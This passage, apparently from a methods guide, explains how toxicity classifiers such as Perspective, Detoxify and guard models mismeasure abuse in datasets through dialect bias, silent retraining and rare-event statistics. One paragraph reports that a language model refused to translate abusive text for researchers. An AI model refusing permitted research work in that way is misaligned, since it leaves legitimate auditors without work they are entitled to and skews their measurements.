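With a score of 0.7 and a prevalence of 5%, the odds that a text is toxic are 2.33 × 0.053, or 0.12, a probability of about 11%. At a prevalence of 1%, the probability falls to about 2%. Even a score of 0.9 gives a probability of only 32% at a prevalence of 5%.

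Vidgen and colleagues estimated that, in the election tweets they studied, a Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to about a 20% probability that a tweet was toxic. The scores still ranked the tweets usefully, since a random toxic tweet scored higher than a random non-toxic one about 90% of the time. An auditor could therefore use the scores to decide which texts to read first, without treating them as probabilities.

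### Silent retraining and closure

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts. This dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators used Perspective to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and published the scores in 2020.

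When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same, unaltered texts in February 2023, they reported 49% fewer toxic prompts, though their detailed counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a drop of 46%. About 10,000 prompts were no longer classified as toxic, and 232 were newly classified as toxic. The number of sentences in the highest quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

The new version of Perspective may have been better, since the original had known faults, but results from different dates are hard to compare. HELM, a set of tests for language models, had published toxicity results for 37 models using scores from different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' outputs, only about six months after HELM began, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models. This altered 24 places in the ranking, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. Comparing dataset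 audits from different years carries the same risk, as it did with the two versions of the *taz* software.

Rescoring everything at once solves this problem, but soon it won't be possible. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

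After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat an audit that used it or run it on a new dataset for comparison. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare other tools with it on those texts. The team recommends treating these scores as a historical reference and using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

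### What the replacements measure

Changing to another classifier usually means changing the definition of toxicity as well. The next table compares the main options.

| Tool | Where its definition comes from | Can the auditor set the definition? | Can the auditor keep one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Labels from Jigsaw's public competitions | Only by retraining it | Yes |
| HateBERT tuned on ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about 13 minority groups | Only by retraining it | Yes |
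| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI's 13 categories | No | No, under the name OpenAI provides |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | A written policy in the prompt | Yes | Yes, by saving the model and the policy |
| General language model | The auditor's prompt | Yes | Reliably only with downloadable weights |

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, and the most similar. It was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It would be a reasonable choice for an auditor who accepts Perspective's definition of toxicity but wants a model that won't change.

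HateBERT is a version of the language model BERT trained further on abusive language. Tuning it on ToxiGen narrows what it detects. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ToxiGen contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. The language model GPT-3 generated the statements, and about half are toxic. The toxic ones tend to be subtler than the insults that simple filters catch, which makes ToxiGen useful for finding prejudice in polite language.

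However, training on ToxiGen gives no particular reason to expect a classifier to catch insults like "you're an idiot", which have little to do with minority groups. Such abuse can be common. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset with labels for toxicity and its targets, 36% of the texts have no target group, and 38% of those are toxic. Half of ToxiGen is toxic, so a classifier trained on it may also overestimate toxicity in an ordinary dataset, which contains far less. Perspective's scores raise the same doubt.

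OpenAI's moderation endpoint, like Perspective, is a free online service that its owner can change, so an auditor who switches from Perspective still depends on the provider. It offers 13 fixed categories, and the name users request for the latest model may refer to a different model next month.

Guard models are language models that check whether a text breaks a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma can both be downloaded. An auditor could give the model a definition that covers only attacks on groups, or one that excludes insults between fictional characters. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but note that whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

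A general language model gives an auditor still more freedom. *TriEval* (2026), a method for testing language models, uses one to judge toxicity because a service like Perspective can change between versions. A hosted language model can change too, so replacing Perspective with one helps only if the auditor records the exact model and prompt and can run them again.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) shows why an auditor should also test the prompt. The researchers audited old newspapers, books and other openly available texts on five dimensions of their own, with scores from 0 to 3. They compared GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 with human annotations. Claude often gave a 3 where people did not, and including examples in the prompt tended to make the models harsher, even when this was inappropriate. Llama 3.1 agreed well with people, so the researchers used it for the audit, with a refined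 prompt written so that only the most offensive content would get a 3.

Even then, Llama 3.1 readily labelled any description of a violent event as toxic. An audit of newspapers could therefore find a lot of toxicity in ordinary war reporting. All three models are now old, and current ones may follow a definition more closely, but an auditor would need to check them against a validation sample to find out.

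There is less evidence on which of these tools is most accurate. Hartmann and colleagues compare the replacements by their definitions, documentation and control over versions, not by their accuracy. An open model and a clear definition make a measurement easier to check, but they don't guarantee that it is accurate. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation by Tonneau and colleagues, in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in realistic conditions but did better than classifiers from academic research. Davidson's classifier also came from academic research, but the evaluation may not have included it.

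### Documents, lines and sentences

A classifier scores whatever text it is given, so an auditor also has to decide how to divide the dataset. ePiC's narratives are short enough to score whole. Web pages and books are too long and have to be split, and how the auditor combines the scores of the parts can matter more than the choice of threshold.

Meta audited its training data with HateBERT tuned on ToxiGen, scoring each line of a document separately and averaging the scores (*Llama 2*, 2023). About 0.2% of the English documents averaged 0.5 or higher, and Meta concluded that the data contained a small amount of toxicity.

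An average can hide a lot of abuse in a long document. Suppose that abusive lines score 0.98 and harmless ones 0.01.

| Invented document | Average score | Highest score | Lines at or above 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 lines, 1 abusive | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 100 lines, 50 abusive | 0.495 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 1 line, abusive | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% |

Meta's method would count only the last document as toxic. One abusive line among 100 barely raises the first document's average, and even 50 abusive lines don't raise the second's quite enough. The 0.2% figure therefore measures the share of documents that are abusive throughout, or nearly so. A much larger share could contain some abuse.

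Using the highest score instead creates the opposite problem of making long documents look toxic mainly because of their length. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless lines, and these mistakes are independent, a harmless document of 100 lines has a 63% chance of containing at least one flagged line. Reporting both the share of flagged lines and the share of documents containing at least one would make both effects visible.

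The unit of text scored also has to match how people will use the score. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) divided documents into samples to train a language model. A whole document's score would have been misleading for its samples, since an abusive passage might fall in only one, so the researchers scored each sample with Perspective. They replaced samples scoring 0.5 or higher with non-toxic text amounting to 4.14% of the dataset. This figure isn't directly comparable with Meta's 0.2%, because the two come from different data, classifiers and units.

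Wang and Levy (2024) measured toxicity sentence by sentence in *BeanCounter*, a dataset of more than 159 billion tokens from documents that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They argue that most toxicity classifiers were trained on short comments or statements and are likely to make mistakes on longer passages. Splitting a document at its line breaks doesn't necessarily help, since a line may be a whole paragraph.

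Because toxic text is rare, Wang and Levy used Perspective to score sentences that mention a nationality, religion, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, rather than a random sample. They left out words such as "Black" and "straight" because these usually meant something else in company filings. For comparison, they drew sentences containing the same terms, in the same numbers, from C4, a large collection of web pages.

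For the most common terms, the average score was between 59% and 90% lower in BeanCounter than in C4. Wang and Levy used the same tool, unit and terms for both datasets. They also compare their average of 0.009 with the 0.10 that other researchers reported for random passages of another dataset, but those researchers used longer passages and an earlier version of Perspective. In tests by Pozzobon and colleagues, retraining alone lowered the average score of the same prompts from 0.29 to 0.19, so retraining could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

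The comparison with C4 also has limits. If a term's average score is 0.009 in BeanCounter, and that is 75% lower than in C4, its C4 average is only 0.036, far below any usual threshold. Differences between such low scores may partly reflect the dry style of company filings. But Wang and Levy also found a difference in content when they read some of the highest-scoring sentences. Those from C4 tended to attack particular groups, while those from BeanCounter tended to come from discussions of animal breeding, illnesses that affect some groups more than others, or behaviour that a company's ethics policy forbids.

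Selecting sentences by the groups they mention also limits the audit to toxicity in statements about those groups. It misses insults that mention none of them, so a filing that called a rival's chief executive an idiot would not affect the result.

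## Which texts do toxicity classifiers misjudge?

The comparison between company filings and web pages is valid only if Perspective makes similar mistakes on both. But many of the false alarms from toxicity classifiers are on certain kinds of harmless text, such as tweets in some dialects, and the classifiers often miss certain kinds of abuse, such as prejudice in polite language. A single error rate for a whole dataset doesn't show these patterns.

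### Dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers mistake African-American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans, for abuse. They used two collections of labelled tweets, including the roughly 25,000 used to build ePiC's hate-speech classifier. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE. In the ePiC classifier's tweets, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", so a model trained on them could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensiveness.

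Sap and colleagues trained a neural classifier on these tweets and tested it on others from the same set. It labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, but only 9.0% of the non-offensive tweets in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because most of the AAE tweets were labelled offensive, and it predicted that label well. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE. The true false-positive rate may be higher than 46.3%, since flagging a harmless AAE tweet counted as correct if crowdworkers had also labelled it offensive.

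Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a predecessor of Detoxify, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. Ghimire treats the whole gap as bias, assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Nobody checked this, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap is error.

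Pairs of sentences with the same meaning avoid this difficulty. In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, although speakers of African American English understand the second as an ordinary way of saying the first.

Part of the bias comes from the people who label the training data. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. When the workers had no information about dialect or race, 42.5% of their answers about tweets in African American English (AAE) were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when they saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the labels still depended on what they knew about the author.

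Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that people with strongly racist beliefs were less likely than others to judge anti-Black language toxic, and more likely to judge African American English (AAE) toxic. A classifier trained on these people's labels would miss some abuse of Black people and flag some harmless text in AAE.

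*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect labels, a model may learn and exaggerate an accidental link between AAE and abuse. Such links can come from how researchers collect tweets. If they search for slurs, as the builders of ePiC's classifier did, the AAE tweets they find will not be typical of the dialect.

### Naming a group

Classifiers can also rate a text as more toxic merely because it mentions a group. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied this in a classifier for comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, using invented sentences that contained common identity terms. In slides from Jigsaw, hosted by the conference organiser Data Council, a classifier trained without precautions scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and "A Muslim is someone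 who follows or practices Islam" at 0.46.

The cause was an imbalance in the training data. People often attack gay people and Muslims online, so the words for them appear in a large share of toxic comments and a small share of harmless ones. In the simple model from the previous section, "gay" would get a positive weight for the same reason as "idiot". To correct this, Jigsaw added 4,620 non-toxic examples from Wikipedia articles to the original 127,820 training examples, to teach the classifier that the words also occur in neutral text.

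This remedy works only for groups that the builders think of. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) searched more widely, looking for words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic in seven countries, including India and Nigeria. It then put each word into 33 template sentences in place of "person". Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" also raised the scores, most of all in sentences that were already moderately toxic. Indian raters found these words no more offensive than words that barely changed the scores.

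When a classifier gives similar sentences different scores, a threshold can flag one and miss the other. In Ghimire's test, toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" at 0.90. A threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second.

### Slurs, quotations and implicit hate

*HateCheck* (2020) is a set of short test sentences, each designed to check one ability of a hate-speech classifier. According to *Checking HateCheck* (2022), *HateCheck* includes 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, which the groups once insulted by them now use for themselves, and 173 examples of counterspeech, which quotes a hateful statement to condemn it. The word "queer" is harmless in "We fought hard for queer rights", for example, but hateful in "That's only natural for a queer like you."

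*HateCheck* originally tested two research models and two commercial services. They correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs but almost all of those with harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", probably because training data contains many examples of friendly swearing but few of friendly slurs. The models also did poorly on counterspeech and negated hate, which *HateCheck* attributes to oversensitivity to particular words.

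The opposite error is to miss hate that contains no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both errors in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version. The harmless sentences resembled hate on the surface, and the hateful ones were all implicit. The table gives the results for three languages and four of the five tools tested. The last two tools are guard models.

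| Tool | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Hindi in Latin letters: harmless flagged | Hindi in Latin letters: hate missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
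| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The test sentences are deliberately difficult, so an auditor should expect much lower error rates on ordinary text. The percentages are still useful for comparing errors. In English, PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate, but it flagged most of the harmless sentences. Sabadin and colleagues all have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them an interest in showing that tools rely too much on words. They didn't test the company's products, and their test sentences and models are public.

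The audit of ePiC apparently flagged no hate speech, so any errors must be hate speech that the classifier missed. The main concern is therefore implicit hate, such as a story whose moral is that women can't handle money.

### Poorly covered languages

The word list in the table flagged none of the Hindi test sentences, whether harmless or hateful. Its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, but the test sentences are in Latin letters, as is much informal Hindi online. An audit using this list would find no abuse in such text, and the lack of false positives could be mistaken for fairness.

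Weak coverage of a language can make a tool too strict as well as too lenient. Of the eleven languages, PolyGuard flagged the most harmless sentences in Arabic, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Arabic-speaking annotators could usually tell the two kinds of sentence apart, averaging 86% accuracy with hateful and harmless sentences weighted equally.

Perspective had similar trouble with insults from other languages. Ghosh and colleagues found that "Motherfucker, let it go!" scored 0.97, but the same sentence with the Hindi equivalent, *madarchod*, scored 0.10. This tests an English sentence with one Hindi word rather than Hindi text, but Indian social media users often mix the languages this way. An audit of Indian tweets in English could therefore miss abuse, even though English was Perspective's main language.

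Perspective erred in the other direction with German, scoring it as too toxic. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) scored 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. To check whether people in those three countries wrote ruder tweets, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The typical German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, so translation alone did not lower the scores.

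At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective would have flagged about ten times as many of these tweets in German as in English. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones. The researchers could not find the cause. Umlauts and particular words did not explain the gap, but a few exact scores made up more than 10% of the German results, which suggests a fault in the model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document its annotators or labelling procedures well enough for outsiders to find the cause of such disparities.

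The fault may already have affected published research. Nogara and colleagues cite a study that used Perspective to score Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found German messages more toxic than English ones. Some or all of that difference could come from errors in Perspective's scores.

### When people disagree about the right answer

These error rates depend on people's judgments of which texts are toxic. For *NLPositionality* (2023), 484 volunteers judged whether 300 texts were hate speech. Participants from racial minorities rated "Justice for the yellow man lol" as hate speech, while white participants were unsure. Whether a tool is wrong to flag that text may therefore depend on which group's ratings are used as the standard.

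Members of the affected group can also disagree with one another about how to judge a text. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women, and had members of the relevant community judge them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The study shows that such disagreement exists, but it can't establish what these communities think, because it had only 21 annotators, recruited through networks for AI researchers.

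The annotators also said whether they would report each post if it came from a member of the group, and whether they would if it came from an outsider. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to their answers for outsiders. Perspective scores posts without information about the author, so it gives the same words the same score whether a friend or an attacker wrote them, and so would a better model with the same input.

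Annotators disagree about more than slurs. French-speaking annotators labelled as hateful 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences in Sabadin and colleagues' test. By their standard, classifiers were right to flag many of the French sentences counted as false alarms. The false-positive rate in such cases depends on whose labels the auditor uses, and a majority label can hide a nearly even split.

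### Do language models make fewer of these errors?

Larger language models make fewer of these errors in some languages but hardly any fewer in others. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a tool scores a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over nine of the eleven languages, this rate rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 54%, so the gap between these two languages and the rest widened.

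In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four moderation tools on the 300 posts with slurs. They compared each system's answers with the majority view of the community annotators on whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions of both uses.

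These scores partly reflect disagreement among the annotators, which makes the majority view an unstable standard. Some tools were also built for other tasks. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed use, is mainly for checking conversations with chatbots.

Rewriting the policy helped some systems, but it could also make them miss real abuse. When Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. An auditor who adds such an exception therefore needs to check which abusive posts the tool now misses.

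The general models in this test, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old, and the guard models in both studies are small. The strongest current models may do much better, but they still can't determine who wrote an anonymous post.

### Translating before classifying

For a language with no good classifier, an auditor can translate the texts into English and classify the translations. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta, compared this with direct classification in 17 languages. Where the available direct classifiers were trained on a different kind of data, the best translation method beat the best direct method in 13 of 16 languages. This comparison may favour translation, because the researchers could choose the best of many combinations of translator and classifier, but translation still did better in 12 languages when they fixed the classifier in advance.

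Translation is less useful when there is already a classifier trained on similar texts in the same language. It worked better than such classifiers in only three of seven languages. It also helped more when the translations were good and the language had plenty of text online, so it helps least in some of the languages that most need an alternative.

Language models also sometimes refuse to translate abuse. Llama 3.1 8B did so in this study, though additional training on translation reduced the refusals in every language. If an auditor discards the untranslated texts, the share of texts flagged as toxic will fall because the most abusive texts are likely to be among those discarded. Translation doesn't correct the English classifier's faults either. For example, the classifier may score a neutral German sentence about Muslims too high even when the English translation is also neutral.

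### Equal toxicity, unequal flagged rates

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in AAE, with 50 toxic posts in each group. Suppose also that a classifier detects 80% of the toxic posts in both groups but wrongly flags non-toxic AAE posts three times as often as non-toxic standard English posts.

| | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxic posts | 50 | 50 |
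| Toxic posts flagged (recall 80%) | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless posts | 950 | 950 |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 12% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 38 | 114 |
| Flagged rate | 7.8% | 15.4% |

Classifier error alone makes the African American English (AAE) posts look about twice as toxic as the standard English subset. Even if none of the AAE posts were toxic, the classifier would flag 12% of them, a larger share than it flags in the standard English subset.

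Missed toxic posts can instead make a subset look cleaner than it is. Suppose a third subset has 1,000 posts in romanised Hindi, again including 50 toxic ones, and the classifier has a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 2% on them. It would flag 10 toxic posts and 19 harmless ones, or 2.9% of the subset. An auditor looking for clean training text might choose this subset, although it contains as much abuse as the others.

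### When a comparison survives

Comparing flagged rates between two subsets is safest when the tool has similar recall and a similar false-positive rate on both. An auditor can check this only by having people label texts from each subset, since a single validation sample might contain very few texts in the rarer dialect or language.

A difference in flagged rates can be too large for unequal error rates to explain. Suppose the classifier had flagged 300 of the 1,000 AAE posts instead of 154, with the same 12% false-positive rate. Even if it caught every toxic post, at least 205 of the 1,000 would have to be toxic. The AAE subset would contain more toxicity than the standard English one, though not by as much as the flagged rates suggest.

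A comparison can also hold if the classifier's errors bias it in the opposite direction. If the classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts in African American English (AAE) more often than other harmless posts, but still flagged a smaller share of AAE posts overall, the conclusion that the AAE posts were less toxic would hold, provided that the classifier didn't also miss more of the abuse in them.

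For sentences about two groups, the auditor can swap the groups' names and score the sentences again. For example, sentences about Muslims might score higher than sentences about Christians. If the gap reverses after the swap, the classifier is reacting mainly to the names. If the sentences originally about Muslims still score higher, something else in them is responsible. However, a swap can produce nonsense, such as Christians observing Ramadan, and the test can't reveal implicit hate that the classifier misses under either name.

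When many subsets are compared, the highest and lowest rates will differ by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with 100 texts and a true error rate of 10%. The observed error rates of the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. The same calculation applies to the share of texts flagged as toxic, so one of ten small subsets will appear to be the most toxic even if all ten have the same true rate.

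The comparison between company filings and web pages meets some of these conditions. Wang and Levy matched the identity terms in the two datasets, so neither had more of the words that trigger false alarms. But Ghosh and colleagues found that such words raise the scores of moderately toxic sentences most. The same word may therefore have raised the score of a dry sentence in a company filing less than that of a livelier one on a web page, which would exaggerate the gap. The high-scoring sentences that Wang and Levy read themselves are better evidence of a real difference.

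## What does the share of flagged text say about the true amount?

If a tool has the same error rates on two datasets, the shares of text it flags in them can be compared, but either share may be far from the true prevalence. In the invented table at the start, the tool flagged 7.8% of the texts when 5% were toxic. The gap tends to be much wider for rarer properties, such as hate speech, which is very rare in ordinary text.

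### A random day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, measured how rare hateful tweets are by sampling from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English, 240,000 in all. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The builders of ePiC's classifier found their tweets by searching for listed terms, and 5% of those tweets were hateful.

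The researchers then tested publicly available hate-speech classifiers, Perspective and two small language models. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's test sentences, 40% on older research datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets.

Average precision measures how well a tool ranks hateful texts above other texts, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. To calculate it, one sorts the texts from highest to lowest score, works out the precision of the list down to each hateful text, and averages the results. If a collection's three hateful texts come 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so average precision is 60%.

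If the collection had ten times as many harmless texts, with the same spread of scores, 20 of them would rank above the second hateful text instead of 2, and 70 above the third instead of 7. The precisions would be 1/1, 2/22 and 3/73, and average precision would fall to 38%, although the tool is no worse at telling the two kinds of text apart. A tool that ranked texts at random would score about 50% on a test set that was half hateful, and about 0.7% on the random tweets. Much of the drop to 9.4% therefore comes simply from hateful texts being rarer in the random tweets.

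Some of it comes from the tweets themselves. Offensive tweets that weren't hateful made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. Hatred of political groups was also much more common on Twitter than in most of the research datasets. The tools did better in languages and countries where the research datasets covered the groups people attacked on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76).

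### When most flags are wrong

Suppose an auditor runs a tool over 100,000 texts, of which 0.7% are hateful. The tool has a recall of 0.61 and a false-positive rate of 2%, the published rates of ePiC's classifier for hateful and innocuous tweets. It finds 427 of the 700 hateful texts and wrongly flags 1,986 of the other 99,300. In total it flags 2.4% of the texts, more than three times the true share, and only 18% of the flagged texts are hateful.

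The next table applies the same two error rates to datasets with different amounts of hate speech.

| Prevalence | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 31.50% | 97% |
| 5% | 4.95% | 62% |
| 0.7% | 2.41% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2.06% | 3% |
| 0% | 2.00% | 0% |

At a prevalence of 5%, the flagged rate is almost exactly right, but only because there happen to be about as many false positives as missed texts. Below that, the flagged rate mostly reflects the false-positive rate. An auditor who saw flagged rates of 2.41% for one dataset and 2.06% for another would probably call them similar, although the first contains seven times as much hate speech.

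When a property is rare, false alarms matter more than missed texts because they can multiply the flagged share many times over, while missed texts can at worst reduce it to zero. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore try to write instructions for the language model that labels their samples so as to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

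### Correcting the flagged rate

If the auditor knows both error rates, it is possible to work backwards from the flagged rate to the prevalence. With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f, the tool flags a share r of the hateful texts and a share f of the others:

Flagged rate = r × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (r − f) × p

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

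p = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (2.41% − 2%) / (0.61 − 0.02), or 0.7%, which is correct. But the calculation depends on the small difference between 2.41% and 2%, so a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the result a lot. In the next table, the true prevalence is always 0.7% and the auditor always assumes a false-positive rate of 2%.

| Actual false-positive rate | Flagged rate | Corrected estimate |
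|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2% | 1.62% | −0.65% |
| 1.6% | 2.02% | 0.03% |
| 2.0% | 2.41% | 0.70% |
| 2.4% | 2.81% | 1.37% |

If the actual rate is 2.4%, the estimate roughly doubles. If it is 1.2%, the estimate is negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) also points out this limitation. A mistake about recall changes the estimate less here. If the actual recall were 0.5 instead of 0.61, the estimate would be 0.57%.

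The false-positive rate could plausibly differ by this much between datasets. ePiC's classifier gave the hate label to 2% of innocuous tweets and 5% of offensive ones. If 13% of a dataset's non-hateful texts were offensive, the overall false-positive rate would be 2.4%, so some extra swearing would be enough to double the estimate. The rate can also vary with dialect and topic.

An error in the false-positive rate affects the correction much less when the property is common. At a prevalence of 20%, mistaking a false-positive rate of 2.4% for 2% would raise the estimate only from 20% to about 20.5%.

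An auditor could measure the error rates on the dataset itself instead of borrowing them. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which applies the correction to antibody tests, divides the uncertainty in the corrected figure into three parts, from the estimates of recall, the false-positive rate and the flagged rate. Running the tool on the whole dataset removes the third part, but the second can be very large. Measuring a false-positive rate of 2% to within 0.2 points takes about 19,000 labelled texts, and the corrected prevalence would still have a margin of error of at least 0.34 points. Counting the hateful texts among those 19,000 would give a margin of 0.12 points.

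Pinterest normally reports its measured rate uncorrected. Dobi and colleagues recommend the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false-positive rate is more than eight tenths of the measured rate.

### What ePiC's zero shows

Ghosh and Srivastava report that their classifier found no hate or toxic speech in 2,500 narratives. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence of −3.4% for a flagged rate of zero and the published error rates, so at least one of those error rates must be wrong for these narratives.

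A result of zero is compatible with a few hateful stories. If recall were still 0.61, the classifier would have a 0.39 probability of missing each hateful story. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing all of them would be 0.39³, or about 6%, for three hateful stories and about 2% for four. A result of zero would then be fairly good evidence that ePiC contains no more than three, or 0.12% of the narratives. But if recall were only 0.2, the classifier would be about as likely to miss all of thirteen hateful stories as it would be to miss all of three at 0.61. If it could not recognise hate in stories at all, it would flag none, however many were hateful.

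The misses may not be independent, either. One worker wrote 168 of the narratives. If that worker expressed the same prejudice politely in several of them, a classifier that missed it once would probably miss it every time.

There were no false alarms among the 2,500 narratives. At the 2% rate that Davidson and colleagues found, the expected number would be 50, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in a billion billion. The rule of three is an approximation for such cases: if something happens in none of n independent cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. That puts the false-positive rate here below about 0.12%, less than a sixteenth of the published figure.

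If the false-positive rate is so different, there is little reason to trust the recall of 0.61 either. Alternatively, someone may have read the flagged narratives and dismissed them all as false alarms, but the paper doesn't mention such a review.

A tool can flag nothing even when there are many problems to find. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on their company's food-ordering chatbot. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check failed none, while people found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that assessed them noted suspected bugs in 125. But the check failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so the notes didn't affect the result. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the true rate from zero flags.

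ePiC's researchers could have got better evidence cheaply. They already paid people to rate 250 randomly chosen narratives for quality. If they had also asked whether each one was hateful, and the answer was always no, the rule of three would have put the prevalence below 1.2%, without any assumption about the classifier.

### How many labels a rare property needs

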